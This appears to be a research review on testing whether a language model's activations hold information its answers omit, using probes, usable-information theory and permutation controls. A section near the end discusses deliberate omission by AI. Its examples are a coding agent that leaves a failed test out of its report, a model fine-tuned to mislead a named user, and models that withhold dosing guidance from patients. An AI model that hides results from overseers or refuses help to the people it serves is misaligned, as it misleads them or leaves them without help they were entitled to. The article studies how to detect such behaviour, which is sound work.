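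Each step from the final state (the last layer's vector at the last position) to the logits and then to the answer can only lose information about the truth. No calculation can add information about the truth that its input lacked, so the lowest achievable losses have a fixed order, which Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) set out in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*:

L(final state) ≤ L(logits) ≤ L(answer)

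The difference between the first two terms is the information lost between the final state and the logits, and the difference between the last two is the information lost in reducing the logits to a single answer. The order still holds if the program draws the answer at random, since the randomness is independent of the truth.

Many probes read an earlier layer, often because they work better there. For example, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes extracted information about confidence best from roughly layers 16 to 24, and that their calibration often got worse in the final layers.

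A single vector from a middle layer doesn't fit into the chain, because the logits are not a function of that vector alone. Later layers use attention to bring in information from other positions. Suppose a prompt mentions a date in its first sentence, and the layer-20 vector at the last position does not yet encode it. If layer 25 copies the date to that position, the logits can reflect it. An ideal probe of the layer-20 vector may then do worse than an ideal predictor that uses the logits.

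The vectors at all positions in layer 20 fit the chain, because the model computes everything after that layer from them. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds a related condition for probes of written reasoning. A probe's estimate of success matches the best estimate from the full text so far only if the vectors it reads retain everything in that text relevant to the outcome.

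Even where the chain applies, a probe can be right every time the model is wrong without having found any information that the logits lack. In a minimal example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, the truth Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final state is Z, and the logits for the answers 0 and 1 are (0, Z − 2).

| Truth | Final state | Logits | Probability of 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, −2) | 0.12 | 0 |
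| 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | 0.27 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the truth is 1. A probe of the final state corrects all of these errors, but the truth can also be read from the second logit, which is −1 when the truth is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The best predictor that sees only the answer has a loss of 0.693 nats, while a predictor that sees either the logits or the final state can have a loss of 0. The final state therefore provides 0.693 nats of information beyond the answer, but none beyond the logits.

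Accuracy on errors is also misleading because selecting the errors sets the model's own accuracy to zero, so almost any other rule will beat it there. In this example, a rule that ignores the activations and always predicts 1 would also be right on every error. A fair comparison requires training a second decoder on the logits and scoring both decoders on the same questions, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did in their experiment.

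### Why ideal predictors make the question trivial

The formula for the gain assumes predictors with unlimited computing power and training data. Such predictors could recover the entire prompt from the activations, so the test would reveal nothing about the model.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same final state. Their proof treats the state as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that any two prompts either produce the same state for every setting of the weights or do so only for a set of settings that has probability zero. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states, then showed that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into the probability-zero set.

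They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from the vectors at all positions in a layer. It tries the tokens in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. Recovering a prompt from the final state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

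*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to a model's next-token probabilities. The proof and its extension both assume that the model computes with infinite precision, but real computers round numbers. Still, other researchers have trained systems that often recover a prompt from a model's output probabilities.

With ideal predictors, the gain depends on the output view and hardly at all on the model. If O is the full set of logits, it determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the activations, so the gain is 0. The gain is also 0 if O includes the question and the full text of the answer, because anyone with a copy of the model could rerun it to get the activations. If O is only a stated confidence, the activations determine the whole question, and an ideal predictor can map any question to its correct answer. Even an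 untrained network with random weights would appear to know every answer, because Nikolaou and colleagues' result also holds before training.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had drawn a similar conclusion about BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If every sentence produces unique vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Researchers would therefore learn something about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT.

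### Usable information

The usual solution is to limit which predictors the test allows. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start with the example of an intercepted message in code. In standard information theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because unlimited computing power could break the code. But the coded message is useless to anyone who can't break it.

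They therefore choose a family of allowed predictors, V, such as all linear probes. Let L_V(X) be the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach with input X, and L_V(∅) the lowest it can reach with no input. The usable information about T in X is

I_V(X → T) = L_V(∅) − L_V(X)

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

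Computation can increase usable information, but not ordinary information. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, a and b, each 1 or −1 at random, and the model's answer is right exactly when the two are equal. Neither entry alone helps predict whether the answer is right, so a linear probe can do no better than forecast 0.5 every time, for a loss of 0.693 nats. If the next layer computes the product ab, a linear probe of that layer can bring its loss arbitrarily close to 0. The layer has added no ordinary information, but it has raised the usable information from 0 to 0.693 nats.

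Researchers disagree about which family to choose. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the best-performing probe available, however complex, because its loss gives the tightest lower bound on the total information. But with enough capacity and data, that approach gives the trivial result again. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes something.

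Linear probes are a natural choice for finding omissions. The model's own last step multiplies a vector by a matrix, so information that a linear probe can read from the final state is in a form that this step could have used. A linear probe is also too simple to store much factual knowledge. If it can judge answers to questions it wasn't trained on, the model has probably already computed most of what the judgment requires.

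Simple families also need less data. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample, and the bound is larger for more complex families. It typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

The same restriction applies to the full test, whose gain becomes

L_V(O) − L_V(O, H)

Hewitt and colleagues call this conditional usable information. A drawback of the restriction is that the gain can be positive even when H contains nothing new. In an example by Liang and colleagues, giving a linear predictor the square of a number it already has reduces log loss by 0.026 nats.

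### Subtracting scores and conditioning on the output

Many studies train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as the output, and subtract one score from the other. The difference shows which source is better on its own, but not what the activations add to the baseline.

Suppose a model's stated confidence splits its answers into two equal groups, one 85% right and the other 55% right. Its activations also reveal whether a question contains a trap. The model answers 80% of questions without a trap correctly and 60% of those with one, and traps are equally common at both confidence levels.

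| | No trap | Trap | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Low confidence | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| All | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The best forecast from the stated confidence alone has a log loss of 0.555 nats. A forecast that uses both the confidence and the activations has a loss of 0.524 nats, so adding the activations lowers the loss by 0.031 nats. Comparing the two separate forecasts would miss this improvement, because the best forecast from the activations alone has a loss of 0.587 nats, and subtracting that from the confidence forecast's loss gives −0.031 nats.

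Hewitt and colleagues' method, conditional probing, avoids the mistake. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. The first probe always has the baseline, so the representation only has to supply what the baseline lacks.

They applied this to ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech in the first of these layers and 0.16 in the second. (A bit is about 0.69 nats.) When both probes also received the word vectors as input, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers had come from the gradual loss of information about the word's identity, which the word vectors already contained.

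Subtraction and conditioning agree when the baseline is a function of the representation and the probe is ideal, because, as Pimentel and colleagues showed, such a probe already has access to everything in the baseline. The logits are a function of the final state, so they meet the first condition. But a real probe may fail to extract the baseline's information from the representation. When Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText, simple word vectors that ignore context, the estimated gain was negative in six of eleven languages. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about parts of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with fastText. The true gain cannot be negative, and the researchers attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data.

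*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) compared predictors that used the output alone, the activations alone or both together in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It measured their performance by AUC rather than log loss. In one task, the models had to recall the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and the predictors had to detect invented ones. In the other, the models answered about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

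| Model and task | Output alone | Activations alone | Both | Activations minus output | Gain from adding activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | −0.045 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | −0.056 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.045 | 0.060 |

The activations add something in all four cases, including the two where subtraction gives a negative number. A high score for the activations alone also doesn't mean that they add much. They were most accurate on the recall task but added the least there, because the catalogue number alone gave an AUC of 0.983 for Qwen.

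### Choosing the output view

The same activations can pass or fail the test depending on what counts as output. In the 70% example, the output was the answer and a stated confidence. Suppose the model's logits had a margin of 2 on the questions in the 90% group and 0.5 on the others. A predictor given the margin would learn to forecast 0.9 and 0.5, and the probe's advantage of 0.102 nats would vanish, because the logits would contain the information that the stated confidence omits.

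Li and colleagues varied the output view by adding the full text of the model's response to their main multiple-choice analysis, which already included the question, the text of the chosen option, the scores of the four answer letters and how often repeated samples agreed. For Llama, which usually explained its choice, this raised the AUC of the output alone from 0.747 to 0.769. The AUC with activations hardly changed, from 0.806 to 0.808, so the gain from activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039. About a third of what the activations had seemed to add was in the explanation. Qwen usually gave only a letter, and its gain barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

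When Li and colleagues removed the answer scores and the agreement between samples from the output, the gain from the activations rose, even though the combined predictor became less accurate. A larger gain can therefore simply mean that the researchers used less of the output.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested models that write code, and its conclusion depends on which confidence score represents the output. A probe of DiffuCoder, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, predicted whether the model's code was correct with an AUC of 0.842. One confidence score reached 0.798, which makes the probe look clearly better, but another, based on the entropy of the token probabilities, reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe's AUC of 0.677 was below the 0.703 of the model's own log probability. Because these comparisons subtract one AUC from another, they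 don't show whether adding the probe to the confidence scores would improve the prediction.

Rounding can also create an apparent omission. Suppose a model states 60% for half of its answers and 80% for the rest, and is right exactly that often. A researcher who puts all the answers in one bin, with an average confidence of 70%, gets a Brier score of 0.21. A probe that recovers the original numbers lowers the score to 0.20, although the model omitted nothing. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that such binning can inflate the grouping loss but never reduce it, and they subtract an estimate of the inflation.

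Output views that look equivalent may also contain different information. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the logits contain one number that the probabilities lack. Sorting the probabilities from highest to lowest, as Liang and colleagues did for one of their views, keeps the shape of the distribution but loses track of which answer each probability belongs to. A gain over the sorted list might therefore come from the missing answer labels.

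The right view to compare against depends on what the person in question can see. A person using a chatbot sees only text, so a gain over the full text measures what that person could learn from the activations. A developer also has the logits, so a gain over the text alone may call for only a different threshold or a displayed probability. Only a gain over the logits gives the developer a reason to read the activations.

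## Degrees and kinds of omission

A gain in log loss can be any size, but the usual description of it, that a model "knows but does not say", is all-or-nothing. In the earlier example, a model stated 70% confidence in every answer while its activations supported 90% for half of them. The description only partly fits those answers, because 90% is not certainty and the stated 70% already expressed some of that confidence.

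*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines knowing and expressing as matters of degree. A model knows whether a statement is true to the degree that a linear predictor can predict this from the model's activations, and expresses it to the degree that someone can tell from the model's answer. These definitions leave open which unit to measure the degrees in.

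### Three measures of one omission

The simplest measure is the gain itself, in nats per answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use a ratio instead. They call I(T; activations) the available information and I(T; answer) the used information, and define

routing efficiency = I(T; answer) / I(T; activations)

If the activations are the final state, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, because the model computes its answer from that state. A third measure subtracts the output's ranking score from the probe's. Villuri and colleagues use AUC as the ranking score, and Gekhman and colleagues use their per-question version of it.

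The three can be compared on a set of 2,000 answers. Half are the 1,000 answers stated with 70% confidence, which a probe split into a group that was 90% right and a group that was 50% right. The other 1,000 were stated with 50% confidence, and half of them were right, but the probe cannot split them further. Overall, 60% of the 2,000 answers are right.

| Forecast based on | Forecasts | Log loss (nats) | Information (nats) | AUC |
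|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 for every answer | 0.673 | 0 | 0.500 |
| stated confidence | 0.7 for half, 0.5 for half | 0.652 | 0.021 | 0.604 |
| activations | 0.9 for a quarter, 0.5 for the rest | 0.601 | 0.072 | 0.656 |

The model uses 0.021 of the 0.072 nats available, or about 29%. It omits 0.051 nats per answer, and the gap in AUC is 0.052.

The first two measures respond differently to the choice of questions. On the original 1,000 questions, the omission was 0.102 nats. The efficiency was 0% because the model's confidence never varied, so it could not show which answers were right. Adding questions with no omission halved the average omission, as it should. It also raised the efficiency to 29%, although the model reported nothing more about any of the original questions. All of the used information comes from the difference in confidence between the original and added questions.

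The ratio is most misleading when little information is available. Suppose one model's activations contain 0.010 nats, of which its answers use 0.001, and another's contain 0.500, of which its answers use 0.400. The first has an efficiency of 10% and the second 80%, yet the second omits about eleven times as much. The first ratio would also be very imprecise, because with 1,000 test questions the standard error on the 0.010 nats would be roughly 0.0045. In one of Karim and colleagues' settings, the activations contained very roughly 0.13 nats, and the error rate did not establish that the answers used any of it. In another, the answers used at least 0.45 of very roughly 2.32 nats.

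Estimating the ratio is awkward too. A probe can miss information, so its result is a lower bound on what is available, and the true efficiency may be below 29%. Karim and colleagues also use a lower bound for the used information, calculated from the error rate ε when M possible answers are equally likely:

I(T; answer) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

Here T is the true answer and h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). With two possible answers and an error rate of ε = 0.2, the answers contain at least 0.193 of a possible 0.693 nats of information about T. The ratio of two lower bounds may be too high or too low. The difference is safer if researchers measure the used information directly, because any amount by which a probe's lower bound exceeds it is then a lower bound on the omission.

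The formula also shows that answers can use information and still be wrong. With two possible answers and an error rate of 100%, it gives the full 0.693 nats, because reversing every answer would make them all correct.

When the output is a single word, a gap in AUC can arise even if the model's threshold is in the best possible place, because one word doesn't show how close the decision was. The AUC of a YES or NO output is the average of the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is YES and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is NO. Suppose the margins for the two kinds of question follow bell curves of equal width, and a threshold midway between them gives 80% accuracy. The AUC of the output is then 0.80, while the AUC of the margin is 0.88.

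### Where the information is lost

Omissions of the same size can have different causes and need different remedies. Villuri and colleagues consider a model whose answers reveal nothing, for example because it answers YES to every question. They distinguish three regimes by measuring how well the margin and a probe each rank the same questions.

| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
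|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | high | high | move the threshold, or change the prompt |
| Misalignment | near 0.5 | high | read or modify the activations |
| Absence | low | low | none that works on the existing activations |

Miscalibration means that the logits contain the information, but the answer doesn't reflect it because the threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose the margins of YES over NO are 3 and 4 on two questions whose answer is NO, and 5 and 6 on two whose answer is YES. All four are positive, so the model always answers YES. Subtracting 4.5 from each margin makes every answer right and requires no access to the activations. In Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, a correction of this kind raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

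In the second regime, the margin itself lacks the information. The margin is a weighted sum of the entries in the final state, and the entries that encode the truth may have weights of zero or nearly zero. For example, if the state is (a, b), where the truth depends only on a and the margin equals b, no threshold on the margin will help. "Misalignment" here refers to the directions of two vectors, not to a model's values. Villuri and colleagues also call this regime "concealment", without implying a purpose.

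The test uses only the margin between two tokens. The logits of other tokens weight the final state differently and may depend on a. If they do, a predictor given the full logits could still recover the information.

Whether information counts as absent depends on the probe. A linear probe would find nothing in the earlier example where an answer was right exactly when two entries of a vector were equal. Villuri and colleagues say that the regime in which information is absent "predicts nothing works". This holds for attempts to read the existing activations better, but the model may still succeed if it reasons in writing or receives the relevant facts again, because it then computes new activations. Karim and colleagues similarly separate remedies that increase the available information, such as retrieving documents or shortening the prompt, from those that improve how that information reaches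 the output.

Most models will fall between these extremes, and log loss can measure how much belongs to each. In the example with 2,000 answers, the part of the omitted 0.051 nats that a predictor can recover from the margin counts as miscalibration, and the rest counts as misalignment. The 0.601 nats of uncertainty that remain even when a predictor uses the activations correspond to absence.

Some failures fit none of the three regimes. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, one model's margin ranked the questions almost perfectly in reverse (AUC 0.03). Swapping the labels fixes this, but moving the threshold would not help. Another model's responses sometimes contained neither YES nor NO. Allowing only those two words prevents this.

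### Confident and uncertain disagreements

The three regimes describe a whole set of answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, instead classified individual disagreements between a probe and a model, using the confidence of each:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
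- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others.

In a confabulation, the activations need not contain the right answer. The model omits its doubt, for example by stating a 70% probability for answers when its activations indicate 50%. Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" for consistency with earlier work but say they do not mean to imply intention.

They tested two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on search-engine questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and factual statements (CREAK). Each question or statement had two possible answers. The last column shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities.

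| Questions | Model | Model's own answer | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no improvement |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no improvement |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. The gains from averaging, which were largest on SciQ, show that the model's probabilities contained information the linear probe missed.

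Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors there. The models' own answers to CREAK were right about half the time, as they would be if a misplaced threshold made a model call nearly every statement true. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts would probably change the results substantially, especially on CREAK.

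The probes also had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe of the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The taxonomy is still useful, but these proportions are weak evidence about current models.

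The word "confabulation" has since taken on another meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it when a model gives a wrong answer, without expressing uncertainty, to every rewording of a question. If the model gets the original wrong but at least one rewording right, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. Neither definition involves activations.

### Ascription universality

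A probe extracts one set of beliefs from a model, and a different method might extract another. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asks for a system whose stated beliefs are at least as good as those that any reasonable method would ascribe to a given computation. One such method is to take the computation's outputs at face value. Another is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must believe.

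Christiano defines "at least as good" from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations and E₁ and E₂ two sets of beliefs. E₁ dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets. Whatever the observer learns about them, the observer's best guess of X is what E₁ says. If a system's stated beliefs dominate every reasonable ascription to a computation C, the system epistemically dominates C. A family of systems is ascription universal if, for every computation, the member assigned to it dominates it.

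Christiano wanted an overseer that knows everything the system it oversees knows. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) describes a version of this requirement for a single system, the one closest to the question of omission. It requires the system's explicit beliefs to contain as much information as the beliefs ascribed to it in any other way. Christiano replied that this version was harder to use in his arguments but probably better in the long run.

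The model that always states 70% fails this condition. Let X be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. If an observer learns that the model stated 0.7 and a probe with a good record gave 0.9, the observer's expected value for X is 0.9, so the model's stated belief does not dominate the probe's. The condition is stricter than the log-loss test, which lets a predictor correct the stated confidence first. A model that always states 90% and is right 70% of the time might omit nothing by that test, but it fails this condition because an observer who knew its record would not accept its 90%.

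Christiano acknowledges that the word "reasonable" is the weakest part of his definition. A reasonable method of ascribing beliefs is not supposed to do the difficult computation itself, but he gives no exact rule for deciding when it does. Choosing a probe family raises the same problem. A commenter on the post objected more generally that nobody can infer beliefs from behavior without assuming something about goals and rationality. For example, a chess program that loses may have misjudged the position or been trying to lose. Christiano's definition does not require choosing between such interpretations, because the system must do as well as every reasonable one.

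Dominance also depends on what the observer knows. If the observer has just thought of a random number, a dominating system must have that number too. A model could therefore fail to dominate without omitting any information it had.

Another objection is that a very simple system can pass. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019) gives the example of a streetlight that turns on in the dark. It "states" everything that anyone could reasonably ascribe to it, but it would be useless as an overseer. A test for omission should still pass the streetlight, because it has no further information to leave out.

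Hubinger's own objection is more serious. Suppose someone copies all the outputs of a deceptive system into a lookup table. The table gives the same misleading answers but has no hidden beliefs, so it might satisfy the definition. Hubinger concludes that the definition must also cover the process that produced the system, and Christiano agreed that the training process was the real concern. Similarly, a language model could learn false answers in training without its activations representing the truth, and no probe would then find an omission.

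### When omission is deliberate

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines a lie by omission as deliberately leaving out key information without stating a falsehood. An omission might count as deliberate because someone trained or instructed the model to leave the information out, which training records or the prompt can confirm. It might also count as deliberate because it serves an aim of the model, but showing this requires evidence about how the model's behavior changes with the circumstances.

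Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a model that developers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. The developers intended the wrong answers, but the model is probably just responding to the name. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. Researchers can look for this dependence by changing what they tell a model about its audience.

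*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a related definition from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if it would see another action as equally good were that outcome guaranteed. Suppose a coding agent leaves a failed test out of its report, and a manager approves the work. If the agent would be just as willing to mention the test if approval were guaranteed, then it left the test out to get approval. If it would still prefer to leave the test out, it may have another reason, such as a habit of writing short reports.

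*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) varied who seemed to be asking a question. In one case, a patient with ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam and no psychiatrist for six weeks asked how to reduce the dose safely. Anthropic's Claude Opus declined to give a schedule in all five responses, but gave one in all five when the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist. Across 22 such pairs and five models, responses to patients scored 0.38 points worse for harmful omissions on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 points worse when a second automated judge was used.

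The model could clearly produce a schedule, but the paired questions also differed in wording and clinical details, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who asked. The second judge found an average gap of only 0.06 for Opus. Llama 4 did poorly with both audiences, so its omissions may reflect ignorance. GPT-5.2 returned nothing for a third of the doctors' questions, almost always because it had reached the output limit. Opus told the patient that it would not provide a schedule, so it withheld the information openly. Gringras suggests that training may penalize harmful advice much more than harmful silence, which could produce this behavior without the model intending it.

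Even a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be playing a role rather than trying to mislead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a secret service agent with something to hide, wrote descriptions of its own posture and voice between the lines of dialogue. The prompt may also have changed what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. People can infer what an animal believes from its actions because they can guess what it wants, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. Smith and colleagues think models acting as agents might provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their statements, but they warn that apparent deception there is often just as hard to label.

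The size of an omission cannot establish whether a model tried to mislead. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) measures the gap between a model's belief and what it commits to, but its rubric does not count a wrong answer as deception without separate evidence of such an attempt. A model that answers YES to every question may omit nearly all the relevant information in its activations because of one misplaced threshold. If a model instead deliberately hid a single yes-or-no fact in 1,000 otherwise complete answers, the omission would average at most about 0.0007 nats per answer, which a test on 1,000 questions could not distinguish from zero.

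## False alarms and missed signals in simulated tests

A test for omitted information can show a gain when the activations add nothing, or miss a real gain. Researchers can measure how often each error happens by running the test on simulated data, where they decide whether the activations add information.

### A test with nothing to find

In September 2026, Liang and colleagues ran such simulations with vision transformers, which classify images, rather than language models. Their internal signal was "routing", the weights that some networks compute, as they run, to decide how to combine earlier layers or which sub-network to use. They summarized each layer's weights by their entropy, which is high when the weights are nearly equal.

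They worked with six models and 10,000 images for each:

1. On half of the images, they fitted a logistic curve that gave the probability of a correct answer at each level of the model's confidence.
2. On the other half, they kept the real confidence and routing but discarded the record of which answers were right.
3. They drew new labels at random from the curve. Where it gave 0.8, the new label was "right" with probability 0.8.
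4. They trained one probe on the confidence and another on the confidence and routing together, then compared their losses on held-out images.

The new labels depend only on the confidence, so the null hypothesis is true by construction and every reported gain is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues drew 100 sets of labels per model and counted a gain when the 95% intervals for the improvements in log loss and Brier score both lay above zero.

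A linear probe showed no gains in 600 comparisons, while a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units showed 308. The network's false-alarm rate ranged from 8% for one model to 100% for another. The confidence-only probe received zeros in place of the routing numbers, following the method of Hewitt and colleagues. This gave the two probes the same number of weights but did not make the comparison fair.

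### Choosing when to stop training

The false alarms came from the rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved copy of the probe from some point in its training. The probe used the early stopping option in scikit-learn, a software package. This option sets aside a tenth of the training data, measures the probe's accuracy on it after each pass through the rest (an epoch), and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

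The final comparison, however, used log loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each forecast falls, so forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 count the same, but if the answer is right, their log losses are 0.60 and 0.05 nats. A probe can therefore reach its best accuracy while its probabilities are still poor.

To isolate this effect, Liang and colleagues trained every probe for 100 epochs and scored each run at two checkpoints, the one with the best accuracy and the one with the best log loss. The excess losses below are relative to the curve that generated the labels.

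| | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average epoch kept, confidence only | 18 | 56 |
| Average epoch kept, with routing | 37 | 42 |
| Excess loss, confidence only (nats) | 0.0264 | 0.0007 |
| Excess loss, with routing (nats) | 0.0144 | 0.0080 |
| Apparent gain from routing (nats) | 0.0119 | −0.0073 |
| False alarms | 50 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Under the accuracy rule, the confidence-only probe stopped training much too early, and routing seemed to help because the probe that included it had trained for longer. Under the log-loss rule, the confidence-only probe was almost ideal, and adding routing made the forecasts slightly worse, as adding useless inputs usually does.

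A separate implementation in PyTorch, another software package, gave 83 false alarms in 120 comparisons under the accuracy rule and none under the log-loss rule. When random numbers replaced the routing signals, the accuracy rule gave 80 false alarms and the log-loss rule again gave none. The problem therefore does not depend on the routing signals, and it could affect any comparison between neural probes that train at different speeds. Nobody has measured how often it occurs in studies of language models.

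### A gain without new information

The linear probe avoided false alarms partly because the simulated labels came from a logistic curve in the model's confidence, which a linear probe can fit. When the true relationship has another shape, a linear probe can show a false gain no matter how much data it has.

In Liang and colleagues' example, the output O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the internal signal is R = O². The answer is right with probability 1/(1 + e^−R).

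| O | R | Chance of being right | Best linear forecast from O | Best linear forecast from O and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |

A linear probe's forecast from O can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as O increases. Since the chance of being right is the same at −1 and 1, its best forecast is the average, 0.654, which gives a log loss of 0.6449 nats. With R as a second input, the probe matches the true probabilities and its loss falls to 0.6192 nats. This is a gain of 0.0257 nats, even though O determines R and the incremental information is therefore 0. A gain of 0.019 nats remains even if R also contains random noise between −0.5 and 0.5.

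A similar error can occur with YES/NO questions. An answer is usually more reliable when the margin between YES and NO is far from 0 in either direction. A linear probe that receives the signed margin can't capture this relationship, so any activation that tracks the margin's size will seem to add information. Adding the absolute value of the margin to the output predictor removes this error.

### Why plain shuffling is the wrong control

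Shuffling the internal signal, so that each case receives the signal of another case chosen at random, can fail to expose a false alarm. In the example with R = O², a shuffled R no longer matches O² and is useless to the probe, so the gain falls from 0.0257 to about 0. A researcher who relied on this drop would wrongly conclude that the real R contained new information.

Shuffling breaks the signal's link to the truth, but also its link to the output. The null hypothesis concerns only cases with the same output, so it allows the signal to be linked to the output.

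If the output takes only a few values, the solution is to shuffle within groups of cases that share a value, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In the example, every case with O = 1 also has R = 1, so shuffling within that group changes nothing. The same is true of the other two groups. The shuffled data therefore give the same gain as the real data, and the test correctly finds nothing unusual.

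A language model's logits almost never repeat exactly, so each group would contain a single case. Grouping similar outputs helps only approximately, because rounding the output can create an apparent omission. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, let any two cases exchange signals but make implausible exchanges rare. Applied to activations, the test has five steps:

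1. Estimate q(h | o), the probability of activations h given output o. This step uses no information about which answers were right.
2. Pair up the cases at random. Swap the activations of cases i and j with odds of q(hⱼ | oᵢ) q(hᵢ | oⱼ) to q(hᵢ | oᵢ) q(hⱼ | oⱼ).
3. Repeat the pairing and swapping for many rounds to produce one permuted data set, and make M such sets.
4. Train the probe on each permuted set and calculate its gain in exactly the same way as for the real data.
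5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of permuted gains at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

Suppose a feature is on for 80% of high-confidence answers and 20% of low-confidence ones. If a high-confidence answer has it on and a low-confidence answer has it off, the odds of swapping their feature values are 0.2 × 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.8, or 1 to 16, so a swap happens about 6% of the time. Two high-confidence answers swap values half the time. The permuted data therefore preserve the relationship between the feature and confidence.

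The permuted sets also must not resemble one another more than they resemble the real data. Berrett and colleagues ensure this by applying swaps to the real data to reach an intermediate arrangement, then generating every permuted set from that arrangement.

If q is correct, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the chosen level, whatever probe the researcher uses. If q is only approximate, the rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Berrett and colleagues cite a proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that, for continuous data, a test that controls false alarms in every case can't detect anything better than random guessing would.

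Liang and colleagues used 79 permuted sets, so the smallest possible p was 1/80, or 0.0125. They counted a result as a detection when p was at most 0.025 for both log loss and Brier score. On the simulated data with nothing to find, the test gave a false alarm in 59 of 3,840 comparisons, or 1.5%.

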